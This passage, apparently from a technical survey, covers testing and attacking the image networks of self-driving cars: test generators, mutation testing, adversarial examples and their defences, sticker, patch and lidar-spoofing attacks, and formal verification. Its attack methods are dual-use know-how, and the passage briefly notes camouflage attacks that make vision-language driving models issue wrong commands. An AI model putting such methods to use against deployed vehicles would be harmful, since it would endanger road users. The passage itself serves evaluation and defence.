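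Test generators also differ in what they alter. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, distinguish those that change pixels, those that change numbers inside a generative network, and those that change a simplified model of the object. DeepJanus, for example, turns a handwritten digit into a vector drawing and moves its control points. Pixel changes usually stay close to the original photograph. A generative network can produce images that differ much more from the original, but their quality depends on how well the network was trained. Vector drawings suit digits, but Riccio and Tonella found no equivalent that worked for complex photographs.

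### Images that no longer show what they should

An animal classifier will name an animal even when given a picture of a car, whereas a program that calculates square roots can reject a negative number. Riccio and Tonella therefore define a valid input as one that someone who knows the field can confidently assign to one of the classifier's classes. A valid image can still have the wrong label. If a generator gradually turns a 5 into a 1 and the network correctly answers "1", the generator records an error because it still uses the label 5.

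To find out how often this happens, they ran five generators on three image classifiers and kept only the images that the classifier seemed to get wrong. They asked 220 people to label the images, two people per image, and dropped any image if its two labellers disagreed about whether it was valid. SVHN consists of photographs of house numbers. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the share of images that people found valid, and the second is the share of those valid images that still showed the original class.

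| Generator | What it alters | MNIST | SVHN | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | pixels | 81% / 92% | 77% / 79% | 90% / 94% |
| DLFuzz | pixels | 100% / 99% | 96% / 50% | 100% / 95% |
| Sinvad | generative network | 100% / 58% | 90% / 9% | 60% / 83% |
| Feature Perturbations | generative network | 99% / 54% | 81% / 46% | 100% / 100% |
| DeepJanus | vector drawing | 100% / 93% | 61% / 9% | not tested |

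Sinvad's images of house numbers look convincing, but only about 8% of them (9% of 90%) are genuine mistakes by the classifier. A tester who trusted the generator's count would report about 12 times the real number of mistakes. The ImageNet figures are much less certain because they come from only 20 images per generator, all generated from pictures of pizza.

Riccio and Tonella also tried two programs that check validity automatically. Both use an autoencoder, which reconstructs images well if they resemble its training data and badly if they don't. The programs agreed with people 78% of the time on average. They rejected most of DeepXplore's digits, which people could read, usually because the background was no longer black. They accepted all of Sinvad's ImageNet pictures, including some that people saw as a jumble of unrelated parts. For road images, such a check could reject a picture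 of an unusual but real pedestrian, which is the kind of test an engineer most wants to keep.

Maryam and colleagues compared variational autoencoders (VAEs) with two other kinds of generative network in the same search, and 364 people judged the results. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), one network generates images while another learns to distinguish them from real ones. A diffusion model starts from noise and gradually removes it. The table shows how many of 100 starting images led to a usable test at the larger of the study's two step sizes. A usable test is a valid image that kept its label but that the classifier got wrong.

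| Images | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 36 | 42 | 12 |
| SVHN house numbers | 8 | 15 | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 animals and vehicles | 4 | 5 | 37 |
| ImageNet teddy bears | 9 | 23 | 46 |
| ImageNet pizzas | 15 | 44 | 63 |

The diffusion model did best on the photographs of objects, which are closer to road scenes than digits are. But it had an advantage, because Maryam and colleagues adapted an existing version of Stable Diffusion to each dataset, while they trained the VAEs on the datasets alone. The diffusion model is slow, taking about 1.9 seconds per CIFAR-10 image compared with 2.5 milliseconds for the VAE. An average search took 14 rounds of 25 images, or about 11 minutes if the diffusion model generates them one at a time.

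Even with the best generator, over a third of the starting images produced no usable test. A team that generates pedestrian images this way still needs people to check the supposed failures before counting them.

### Testing the tests with faulty networks

Mutation testing, which Kim and colleagues used in their critique of NLC, reverses the procedure. The tester leaves the images alone and counts how many mutants (faulty copies of the network) they expose. In the simplest version, an image kills a mutant if the original network gets it right and the mutant gets it wrong. Kao and colleagues give the usual formula:

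mutation score = mutants killed / all mutants

Unlike neuron coverage, the score depends on the network's answers. But it measures only how well the tests detect the kinds of fault someone chose to introduce.

DeepMutation, from 2018, introduced faults before or after training. Changing a trained network is quick, since a program can simply add random noise to some weights or swap neurons within a layer. Faults introduced before training take longer to test, because the tester has to alter the data or the training program and then retrain the network. DeepCrime introduces faults before training, using 24 kinds of change drawn from studies of developers' real mistakes, such as choosing a poor learning rate or leaving out an activation function. Because training is partly random, DeepCrime trains each mutant several times and uses a statistical test to decide whether the images have killed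 it.

*TensorMutation* (Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski, 2026) cites a comparison on LeNet-5, a small network for recognising digits. Mutation analysis took less than 49 minutes with DeepMutation++, which changes trained networks, and more than 123 hours with DeepCrime. In an earlier study, Ahmed and colleagues found that DeepCrime's mutants resembled real faults more closely.

TensorMutation is meant to produce mutants similar to DeepCrime's without retraining. It uses a network trained on 25,252 pairs of original and faulty networks, made with DeepCrime, to predict how a given fault changes the weights. To make a new mutant, the tester chooses a fault, and the program adds the predicted changes to the trained network's weights.

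To compare a mutant with a real fault, Ahmed and colleagues train each of them up to five times, or apply the change to five trained copies. For each test image, they record the share of the mutant's copies that it kills and the share of the real fault's copies that it kills. They add up the smaller of the two shares for every image, then divide by the sum of the larger ones to get the similarity. If three images kill 100%, 40% and 0% of the mutant's copies, and 60%, 80% and 20% of the real fault's copies, the similarity is (0.6 + 0.4 + 0) / (1 + 0.8 + 0.2) = 0.5.

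| Source of the mutants | Median similarity to 12 real faults |
|---|---|
| TensorMutation | 0.181 |
| DeepCrime | 0.130 |
| Random weight changes of the same size as TensorMutation's | 0.117 |
| DeepMutation++ | 0.058 |

Only the difference between TensorMutation and DeepMutation++ is statistically significant. Given the result for random changes, much of TensorMutation's advantage may come from making changes of a suitable size rather than from predicting the effect of a particular fault. All four similarities are also low. The study covers only small classifiers without convolutional layers, so it provides no evidence yet about networks like SMIRK's detector.

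The real faults used for comparison also have problems. Ahmed and colleagues cite one study that could reproduce only 54% of the faults in existing collections, and another that could reproduce about 3% of the machine-learning bugs it examined from GitHub and Stack Overflow. Every method scored zero for two of their own 12 faults. One of these had seven test inputs, and the other had 200, of which only two were different.

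One survey found 16 studies with collections of real faults, and all but one of the collections concern mistakes in the program rather than in the data. A pedestrian detector may well fail because nobody collected pictures of people in long coats, but these collections contain few faults of that kind. A high mutation score is therefore weak evidence that a test set would reveal missing data of this kind.

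### Choosing which images to label

A fleet of test cars can record far more images than people can label. Test selection looks for images that the network probably gets wrong, so that people can label those first.

DeepGini uses the network's own uncertainty. If pᵢ is the probability that the network gives to class i, the score of an image is:

1 − Σ pᵢ²

An image with probabilities of 0.5 for "pedestrian" and 0.5 for "background" scores 0.5, while one with 0.98 and 0.02 scores about 0.04. People label the images with the highest scores first. *Learning-Based Testing for Deep Learning* (Rahman and Eisty, 2025) cites evidence that this order finds mistakes more efficiently than random or coverage-based selection. However, confident mistakes get low scores. If the detector is 98% sure that a child in a costume is background, the image ends up near the bottom of the list.

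When a supplier provides only a network's final answers, without probabilities, Rahman and Eisty train a second network to imitate it. They start with a small set of images, alter them, and add to the training set those on which the two networks disagree. They then make mutants of the imitation and rank each new image by how many mutants change their answer. An image whose class changes easily probably lies close to the boundary between two classes. To save time, they use a statistical test to decide when the result is clear enough to stop running an image through more mutants.

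Rahman and Eisty report that their method found faults faster than the methods they compared it with. They ranked only adversarial images, so the result may not hold for ordinary road scenes. The method also has to query the supplier's network to train the imitation, which uses up some of the saving.

The error rate on images selected in this way does not measure the detector's error rate on the road. If 30 of the 100 most doubtful images contain a missed pedestrian, the rate over the whole recording could still be far below 30%. Estimating that rate also requires a random sample of images from the recording.

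### From single images to a moving car

The experiments with recorded photographs are offline tests, in which the network's answer does not affect the next image. In a moving car, each steering or braking decision changes what the camera sees next. Closed-loop testing includes this feedback, either in a simulator or in a real vehicle.

Two steering networks can have the same offline error and drive very differently. Suppose both are wrong by one degree on every image, one alternately to the left and right, the other always to the left. Both have a mean squared error of 1, but the second pulls the car steadily to the left. Whether the second network corrects this drift depends on how it steers when the camera is left of the lane's centre. The Udacity recordings contain few such images if the human driver stayed in the middle of the lane.

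The same applies to SMIRK's limit of 7% missed pedestrians within 50 metres. A detector could meet it by missing each person in about one image out of 14, which might delay braking by a fraction of a second. At 70 km/h, a car travels about two metres in a tenth of a second. Another detector could meet the limit by missing seven out of 100 people in every image they appear in, so the car would never brake for them. An offline test that only counts missed rectangles would give both detectors the same result. Grouping the images by person would show the difference without any driving.

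Pei and colleagues illustrate DeepXplore with a darkened road image for which a network steers right, towards a guardrail, instead of left. They describe this as a crash, but the network only processed a recorded image. The consequences of this error on the road would depend on the car's speed, its position and the network's outputs for the next few images.

A closed-loop simulation can calculate these consequences, including whether the car hits the pedestrian and at what speed. Its results apply to a real car only if the detector performs about equally well on simulated and real images and the simulated car brakes like the real one. A manufacturer can check the first condition by recreating photographed scenes in the simulator and comparing what the detector misses in each version. To check the second, it can repeat some of the simulated scenarios on a test track with a dummy and compare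 when braking starts and the speed at impact. These scenarios should include some in which the simulated car fails, because if the car stops easily in every scenario, the simulator and the track will agree even if the simulator is poor at predicting failures.

A track test covers only conditions that someone has thought of. Tian and colleagues list an incident at a 2014 Hyundai competition in which a car's sensors missed lane markings and pedestrians. According to the report they quote, the cause was the changing angle of the car in the rain together with the direction of the sun. A rain filter on a photograph would not reproduce that combination, and a simulator would only if its developers had modelled the car's movement, the rain and the glare together.

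Road tests can reveal such combinations without anyone predicting them, but they take a lot of driving. In Banerjee and colleagues' study of disengagements, a human driver had to take over about once every 200 miles on average. Engineers can rebuild these situations in a simulator and vary them, which gives them more tests from each takeover and keeps the scenarios closer to what happens on real roads.

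## Adversarial examples and the defences against them

Some of the test generators described above search for a small change that makes a network give a wrong answer. An attacker can use the same kind of search to make adversarial examples. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) traces the interest in small changes to Szegedy and colleagues, who in 2013 altered correctly classified images so slightly that people typically saw no difference, but the classifier gave them a different label.

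### The attacker's goal, knowledge and allowed change

No detector can withstand an attacker who is free to do anything, such as cover the camera, so every proposed defence needs a threat model. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) describe a threat model as a set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. They argue that without one, experiments either cannot disprove a claim of robustness or disprove it trivially.

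An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the particular wrong answer the attacker wants. Against a pedestrian detector, a hiding attack causes the detector to miss a person, and an appearing attack causes it to report a person who isn't there. These attacks lead to SMIRK's two hazards, the missed pedestrian and ghost braking.

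A white-box attacker knows the network's structure and weights. A black-box attacker does not, but may be able to submit images and see the network's outputs. A black-box attacker can also alter an image to fool a substitute network and hope that it fools the real one too, an effect called transfer. Carlini and colleagues advise defenders to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, as cryptographers do. A defence may depend on a secret only if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker can't work it out by querying the system.

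Most research limits the change to each pixel. Under the ℓ∞ limit, no colour value may change by more than ε. Colour values usually run from 0 to 255, so ε = 8/255 on a scale from 0 to 1 means that a value of 100 can become anything from 92 to 108. The ℓ2 limit applies to the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A CIFAR image has 3,072 colour values, and changing all of them by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74. The ℓ2 limit of 0.5 that researchers often use is therefore much tighter overall, although it allows a larger change to a few pixels.

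Real attackers rarely face limits like these. Gilmer and colleagues list looser ones, such as keeping the content of the image recognisable or not looking suspicious. Stickers that an attacker puts on a stop sign can be visible, as long as passers-by take them for ordinary stickers.

### Why tiny changes add up

Suppose a program scores an image by adding up weighted inputs, as a neuron does before it applies its function, and reports a pedestrian if the score is above zero:

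score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

If an attacker can change each input by at most e, the most damaging choice is to lower every input with a positive weight by e and raise every input with a negative weight by e. Each input then lowers the score by e times the absolute value of its weight, and together they lower it by:

e × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

With 1,000 weights of size 0.01 and a change of e = 0.02 to each input, the score falls by 0.02 × 1,000 × 0.01 = 0.2. Each input contributes only 0.0002, but together they are enough to make the detector miss a pedestrian with a score of 0.15.

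Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. If each input moves up or down by 0.02 at random, the standard deviation of the shift is 0.02 × 0.01 × √1,000, or about 0.006. A detector can therefore work well with a noisy camera and still be easy to attack.

For very small changes to its input, a neural network behaves almost like a linear model, with the gradient in place of the weights. The standard search, projected gradient descent, takes a small step in the direction that most increases the network's error, moves any value changed by more than the limit back to the limit, and repeats. Researchers use this search both to test defences and to train networks.

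### Training on attacked images

In adversarial training, the network learns from images that the training program has already attacked. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, give the objective that Madry and colleagues use:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ of ℓ(x + δ, y; θ) ], where no value in δ exceeds ε in size

Here x is a training image, y is its correct label, θ is the network's weights, and the loss ℓ measures how far the network's answer is from the label. The inner part finds the change δ that increases the loss most, and the outer part adjusts the weights to minimise the loss on the changed images. The training program can only approximate the inner part, so it runs projected gradient descent on each batch of images and then trains the network on the results with the original labels.

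Each step of the search takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step, so a ten-step search multiplies the computation needed for training by roughly 11. The finished detector runs as fast as one trained without the search. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still lists poor scaling with model size among the method's weaknesses.

Adversarial training fails against kinds of change that it did not include. Athalye and colleagues note that networks trained only on ℓ∞ changes gain limited robustness to changes measured in other ways. A sticker changes a few pixels by a large amount, so training against changes of at most 8/255 per pixel gives no assurance against it.

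### Cleaning the image, raising an alarm and combining networks

Input purification uses a program to remove noise from the camera image or redraw it before the network classifies it. Developers can add this to a finished network without retraining it. If the cleaning step is a smooth calculation, an attacker can include it when calculating the gradient. Some developers therefore chose steps that have no usable gradient. Because a cleaned image looks almost the same as the original, Athalye and colleagues could still attack these defences by running the cleaning step normally but calculating the gradient as though it changed nothing. Their attacks reduced the accuracy of one such defence on ImageNet pictures to 0%. Steps that change the image at random were no safer, because an attacker can average the gradient over many random draws.

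A detection defence leaves the image unchanged and raises an alarm if the image, or the activations it causes, look unusual. The attacker must then fool both the network and the detector. One way is to craft an image whose activations resemble those of an ordinary image from another class. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) found this effective against many detectors. The activations then differ little from those seen in training, so a detector that compares the two, much as surprise adequacy does, is unlikely to flag the image.

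The car's response to an alarm also matters. SMIRK brakes only if the image passes its check for unfamiliar input, so an attacker can prevent braking by triggering that check, without fooling the pedestrian detector.

An ensemble runs several networks on the same image and combines their answers, in the hope that an attack on one will not work on the rest. But a white-box attacker can treat the ensemble as one large network and follow the gradient of the combined answer. Tramèr and colleagues broke two defences of this kind. For one, Ensemble Diversity, they list a better choice of search method and settings as the main improvement to the attack. Black-box attackers may also succeed if the networks share weaknesses, which is likely when the networks are trained on the same photographs.

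### Why so many defences looked better than they were

Researchers have repeatedly overestimated their own defences. Carlini and Wagner evaded ten detection methods in 2017. The following year, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. These defences make it harder for an attacker to search for adversarial examples, but the examples still exist. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. They did not break the adversarial training method of Madry and colleagues, and a model trained with it still classified 47% of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly.

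A later defence, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps the k largest outputs in each layer and sets the others to zero. A slight change to the image can alter which outputs are kept, so the network's answer changes abruptly and its gradient becomes useless to an attacker. This stops a simple gradient search but doesn't make the network any better at recognising altered images.

Athalye and colleagues describe several checks on how a defence was evaluated. If any of them fails, the attack used was probably too weak. An attack in many small steps should succeed at least as often as one in a single step. White-box attackers can do everything black-box attackers can, so they should not do worse. Random guessing should not find adversarial examples that the gradient search misses, and an attacker who can change the input without limit should always succeed.

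An adaptive attack is designed with full knowledge of the defence it tests. According to Tramèr and colleagues, almost no defences underwent adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. The researchers still broke all 13 defences they selected from recent conferences, mostly with simpler attacks than the developers had used. Many developers had reused an attack that worked on an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. The developers of 12 defences accepted that the new attacks worked, and the developers of the other did not reply.

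This work led to rules for evaluating defences. Carlini and colleagues want developers to state the threat model precisely, stay within it, and try as hard as they can to break their own defence. Running existing attacks with default settings is not enough. Tramèr and colleagues add that the attack should target the whole defence, including any cleaning step, and pursue a goal that corresponds to a wrong answer from the model. They also recommend publishing failed attempts, so that others can see how the evaluators found the attack.

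Benchmarks need a more uniform test, so many now use AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that requires no tuning. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) describes a tool that partly automates adaptive attacks, which Tramèr and colleagues insist cannot be done. The tool assembles an attack for each defence from reusable parts. On 24 defences, it found 3.0% to 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack for ten models and did about equally well or better on the others. A score against AutoAttack is therefore an upper bound on robustness, since a better attack can only lower it. Only a certified defence, which comes with a proof, can rule out every attack within the stated limit.

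### Robust accuracy and its price

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under attack. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, measures it with AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that, as of July 2026, the most robust CIFAR-10 model classifies 75.28% of images correctly under attack at an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, compared with 93.6% without an attack.

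This is clear progress from the 47% in 2018, although the attacks were not identical. *Auto-ART* (2026) lists 70.69% for a model from 2023, so later improvement has been slower. The best model still misclassifies one in four attacked images in a test that uses tiny pictures and ten classes.

Bunzel also compared all 186 models on the leaderboard with ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture. The last column below shows how much less accurate the leaderboard models are on unaltered images.

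| Images and limit | Models | Mean accuracy without attack | Mean accuracy under attack | Mean loss on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

About half of these comparisons use a related architecture because Bunzel found no published figure for the exact one. Two robust models were slightly more accurate than their ordinary counterparts, so the loss of accuracy may not be inevitable, but it is large for most models. Even the most robust CIFAR-10 network gets 6.4% of unaltered images wrong, compared with 0.5% for the best ordinary one.

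If adversarial training reduced a pedestrian detector's accuracy on ordinary images by a similar amount, the detector would miss more people on every journey to protect against attacks that most cars may never encounter. A supplier that offers a robust detector should therefore report how often it misses pedestrians in ordinary images, alongside the same figure for the same network without adversarial training.

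### From stickers on stop signs to commercial cars

In the best-known road example, a few carefully placed stickers made a classifier mistake a stop sign for a speed-limit sign, as *Simple Physical Adversarial Examples against End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models* (2019) summarises the early results. These early studies used single images and limited experimental settings. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported altered signs that consistently fooled the sign recognition of a commercial car, and claimed to be the first to do so.

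A car approaching a stop sign sees it many times, and a few correct detections may be enough to make it stop. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested how altered signs affect a complete driving system. They printed stop signs from three earlier attacks, filmed them at distances from 45 to 4 metres, and recorded how often four detectors missed them. They then fed these rates into a simulated car with tracking, planning and braking. The attacks hid the sign about 45% of the time on average, but the car stopped in every run at 25, 30 and 35 mph. At 30 mph it needs about 15 metres to brake, and under one of the attacks the detector still detected the sign in 90.4% of images taken from 15 to 20 metres away.

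The highest success rate in the study, 71.2%, also overstates the effect of the stickers. It is an average over nine distance ranges, and the detector in question never detected even the unaltered sign from more than 20 metres away. By the same calculation, a sign without stickers would have a "success rate" of 66.4%.

The attacks were harmless largely because of how they were designed. When the same team accounted for the car's braking distance, the rate of stop-sign violations rose by around 70%. A vehicle that withstands the published attacks may therefore still fail against an attacker who considers the whole system.

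The most extensive test on real cars appeared at the security conference NDSS 2025. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried three hiding attacks on four car models from 2023 and 2024. They prepared each attack on two substitute networks, because manufacturers keep their own networks secret. Two of the cars recognise stop signs and three recognise speed limits, which gave 30 combinations of car, sign type, attack and substitute network. The attack never worked in 28 combinations. In the other two, both involving stop-sign recognition on the same car, it worked in all three attempts. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers.

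The researchers suggest that memory is part of the explanation. Three of the four cars kept a sign in memory for at least a minute after it was hidden, and dropped it only after driving past its position. A hiding attack on such a car has to succeed every time the car might detect the sign, whereas an appearing attack has to succeed only once. If the car has five independent chances to detect a sign, a hiding attack that works 80% of the time on each chance succeeds overall with a probability of 0.8⁵, or about 33%. An appearing attack that works only 20% of the time on each chance succeeds with a probability of 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. One pair of attacks showed the same pattern in tests with printed signs and several academic detectors. Once the calculation allowed for memory, the hiding version succeeded 12.4% of the time and the appearing version 64.2%.

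Memory can't be the whole explanation, though, because the one car without it resisted every attack and the car that failed twice had it. The team tested the cars only at 5 mph in bright daylight and tried no appearing attacks, although its own analysis suggests that these are the more dangerous kind. It estimates that the results apply to at least 33.2% of cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. That figure counts every sale by five brands, although the team tested only one model each from four of them.

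A pedestrian detector cannot use this kind of memory, because a pedestrian does not stay in one place. Object tracking typically drops a lost object within three seconds. The low success rate of attacks on signs is therefore weak evidence about attacks on pedestrian detection.

### People, lidar and driving models that use language

There is much less evidence on pedestrians. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) reports that a printed pattern worn on a person's chest was effective at preventing detection as a car approached at about 7 km/h. But the person stood still and faced the camera, a phone inside the car, and the car had no braking system that relied on the result. *Safety2Drive* (2025), a benchmark of driving scenarios, found that physical attacks lowered detection in most cases, but their effect depended on the situation. Patches had a notable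 effect in a scenario with oncoming traffic and very little in a right turn, while the reverse was true of painted camouflage.

Some attacks do change how the car moves. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites work by Sato and colleagues in which a patch on the road surface made an automated lane-centring system steer the car out of its lane before a driver could react. Lane centring steers continuously, so an earlier correct detection cannot prevent the error, whereas it could with a stop sign.

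Attacks on lidar mostly target the sensor, and adversarial training of the network does not stop them. Lidar measures distance by sending out laser pulses and timing their return, and an attacker's laser can add false returns or drown out real ones. Manufacturers have responded with random pulse timing and with pulses that carry a recognisable pattern. *Navigating Threats* (2024) reports that lidars with these features have different weaknesses from first-generation lidars, including vulnerability to attacks that need no synchronisation with the sensor. According to *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026), earlier research found that existing countermeasures could not prevent missed pedestrians. The paper proposes reconstructing the scene from the full waveform of the returning light, because the distance points the sensor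 normally outputs may be little more than noise.

Lidar also helps some cars to find their position on a map. In *SLAMSpoof* (2025), false laser returns caused position errors of more than 4.2 metres, wider than a typical lane, in all three localisation algorithms tested on ground vehicles. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) extended the attack to places with many landmarks, such as city streets, where earlier versions often failed. It also presents a countermeasure that uses the car's motion sensors to estimate how far the car has moved and treats a disagreement with the lidar as a sign of an attack. The motion sensors do not receive the attacker's laser light, so this check is more independent than a second network that processes the same image.

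Newer driving systems combine camera images with a language model that describes the scene and chooses an action. These models are also vulnerable to attacks, although researchers hoped they would handle unexpected situations better. *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports camouflage patterns that, when seen from different viewpoints, led several of these models to give wrong driving commands. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) more usefully compares systems in closed-loop simulation. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* concludes that no defence yet combines scalability, proof and practical robustness for deployed systems that process both images and text.

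### Attacks compared with fog, glare and unusual objects

Gilmer and colleagues question whether research on small changes has much to do with security. They describe most of it as "toy games" and argue that anyone who studies a threat model for security reasons should name at least one realistic attacker who fits it. Carlini and colleagues, who support the research, concede in a footnote that real attackers may have little financial motive to harm self-driving cars. *Ares* (2022) cites a survey of practitioners in which most organisations knew about adversarial examples but thought the subject "looks futuristic".

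Carlini and colleagues reply that attacks can also test for rare failures. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, but a deliberate search may find it quickly. They accept that resisting small changes does not make a network robust in more realistic situations, but they think a network that fails on small changes will almost certainly fail in those situations too.

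The argument about rare failures holds only for the changes that the search covers. Fog and glare alter large parts of an image by far more than 8/255, and an image of a person carrying a mattress is not a slightly altered version of another image. A detector could reach 100% robust accuracy at that limit and still fail in all three cases.

Glare has a better-documented link to actual crashes than stickers do. *PaniCar* (Feldman, Shams and colleagues, 2025) started from 16 reported crashes in which Teslas with Autopilot engaged hit parked emergency vehicles. Feldman and colleagues filmed a car with flashing emergency lights through the front camera of a Tesla Model 3 and ran four common detectors on the video. With the lights off, the detectors recognised the car with a confidence above 0.9. With the lights on, the confidence of three of them repeatedly fell below 0.4, low enough for a typical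 threshold to discard the detection. The effect occurred mainly in the dark. The researchers did not have access to Tesla's detector, so they could not establish that glare caused the crashes. Investigators have named driver distraction as a primary cause.

Their countermeasure combines purification with an ensemble, two methods that have performed poorly against attackers. One network removes the flare, a detector retrained on images of emergency lights processes the result, and the software merges its detections with those of the original detector. On two detectors, this raised the average confidence by 0.20 and the lowest values by 0.33, while processing 30 to 50 images per second. These methods can work here because flashing lights do not adapt to the defence. Fog does not adapt either, and Tian and colleagues reduced steering errors by retraining on artificial fog. Unusual objects are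 harder to prepare for, since developers do not know in advance which ones to include in the training data.

For a pedestrian detector, it therefore makes sense to test darkness, glare and bad weather before small pixel changes, and to accept the loss of accuracy from adversarial training only if the safety analysis identifies a plausible attacker. An ordinary road hazard can also be used in an attack, because anyone can buy emergency lights and switch them on beside a road. When Feldman and colleagues reported their findings, the US road safety regulator replied that it knew of driver assistance systems that had not responded properly to flashing emergency lights. Tesla replied that adversarial changes to the environment were outside the scope of its programme that rewards reports of security flaws, although nobody had attacked the cars in the 16 crashes.

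## Proving robustness with formal verification and randomised smoothing

Formal verification and randomised smoothing can rule out every attack within a stated limit. Formal verification uses the network's weights to calculate which outputs are possible. Randomised smoothing adds noise to an image many times and counts how often the network gives each answer.

### What a verifier has to show

A verification problem consists of a network F, a set of inputs X and a property P. The verifier must find out whether this statement is true:

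for every x in X, the output F(x) has property P

For a pedestrian detector, X might contain every image that differs from a given photograph by at most 1/255 in each colour value. P might be that the detector reports the person in the photograph with a confidence above its threshold. Any image in X for which P is false is a counterexample, which in this case is an adversarial example.

A verifier is sound if it never proves a false statement, and complete if, given enough time, it settles every problem with either a proof or a counterexample. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) calls sound but incomplete methods conservative, because they may fail to certify a network even when no counterexample exists. Soundness matters more than completeness for safety evidence, because an unsound verifier may certify a detector that misses people,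 while an incomplete one may leave a good detector without a proof.

### Interval bounds

The simplest sound method calculates a lowest and highest value for each neuron, layer by layer. Take the two neurons from the coverage example, with an output y that means "pedestrian" when it is above zero:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = h₁ − h₂

Suppose the input is (1, 0.2) and each value can change by up to 0.1, so x₁ lies in [0.9, 1.1] and x₂ in [0.1, 0.3]. Then x₁ − x₂ lies in [0.6, 1.0], and so does h₁. The sum x₁ + x₂ − 1 lies in [0, 0.4], and so does h₂. Therefore y lies between 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and 1.0 − 0 = 1.0. Since y stays above zero, the network classifies every input in the region as "pedestrian".

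The exact range of y is only [0.4, 0.8]. Neither sum can be negative here, so ReLU changes nothing, and y = (x₁ − x₂) − (x₁ + x₂ − 1) = 1 − 2x₂. The interval method gives a wider range because it treats h₁ and h₂ as independent. Its lower bound of 0.2 would require x₁ to be 0.9 in one neuron and 1.1 in the other at the same time.

### Linear relaxation and branch and bound

This looseness can prevent a proof when the region is larger. If each input can change by 0.2, h₁ lies in [0.4, 1.2] and h₂ in [0, 0.6]. The interval method can then only show that y is at least −0.2, which doesn't rule out a missed pedestrian.

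Linear relaxation keeps track of how each neuron depends on the inputs. This is easy for h₁, whose sum is always positive. The sum in h₂, which we can call s, now runs from −0.2 to 0.6, so ReLU bends within the range. The verifier replaces the bend with straight lines above and below it. The upper line joins the two ends of the range, which gives h₂ ≤ 0.75s + 0.15. Substituting this into the formula for y gives:

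y ≥ (x₁ − x₂) − 0.75(x₁ + x₂ − 1) − 0.15 = 0.25x₁ − 1.75x₂ + 0.6

The right-hand side is smallest at x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 0.4, where it equals 0.1. This proves that the network still outputs "pedestrian".

If the bound is still too loose, the verifier can split the problem into cases, using a method called branch and bound. When s is zero or more, y = 1 − 2x₂, which is at least 0.2. When s is negative, h₂ is zero and y = x₁ − x₂, which is at least 0.4. The lower of these two bounds, 0.2, is the exact minimum of y.

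If a network has n neurons whose outputs can switch between zero and positive, the verifier may have to check up to 2ⁿ cases. It usually checks far fewer, because it drops a case as soon as the bound for that case proves the property, but verifying a large network can still take impractically long. The verifier can also split the input region, which works well when there are only a few inputs.

### Which networks the verifiers can handle

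VNN-COMP is an annual competition for verification programs. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report results for 13 programs in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Programs earned 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample and lost 150 for each wrong result. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxation with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

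The table shows the winner's results on some of the problem sets. The cruise-control set belongs to a separate track. A network's parameters are its weights and biases.

| Networks | Problems | Proved | Counterexamples | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu aircraft collision avoidance, 300 neurons each | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Adaptive cruise control | 50 | 34 | 16 | 0 |
| VGG-16 for ImageNet, 138 million parameters | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
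| Two ResNets for CIFAR-100, 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Two vision transformers for CIFAR-10, 68,000 to 76,000 parameters | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Small YOLO object detector | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Three traffic-sign classifiers, 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

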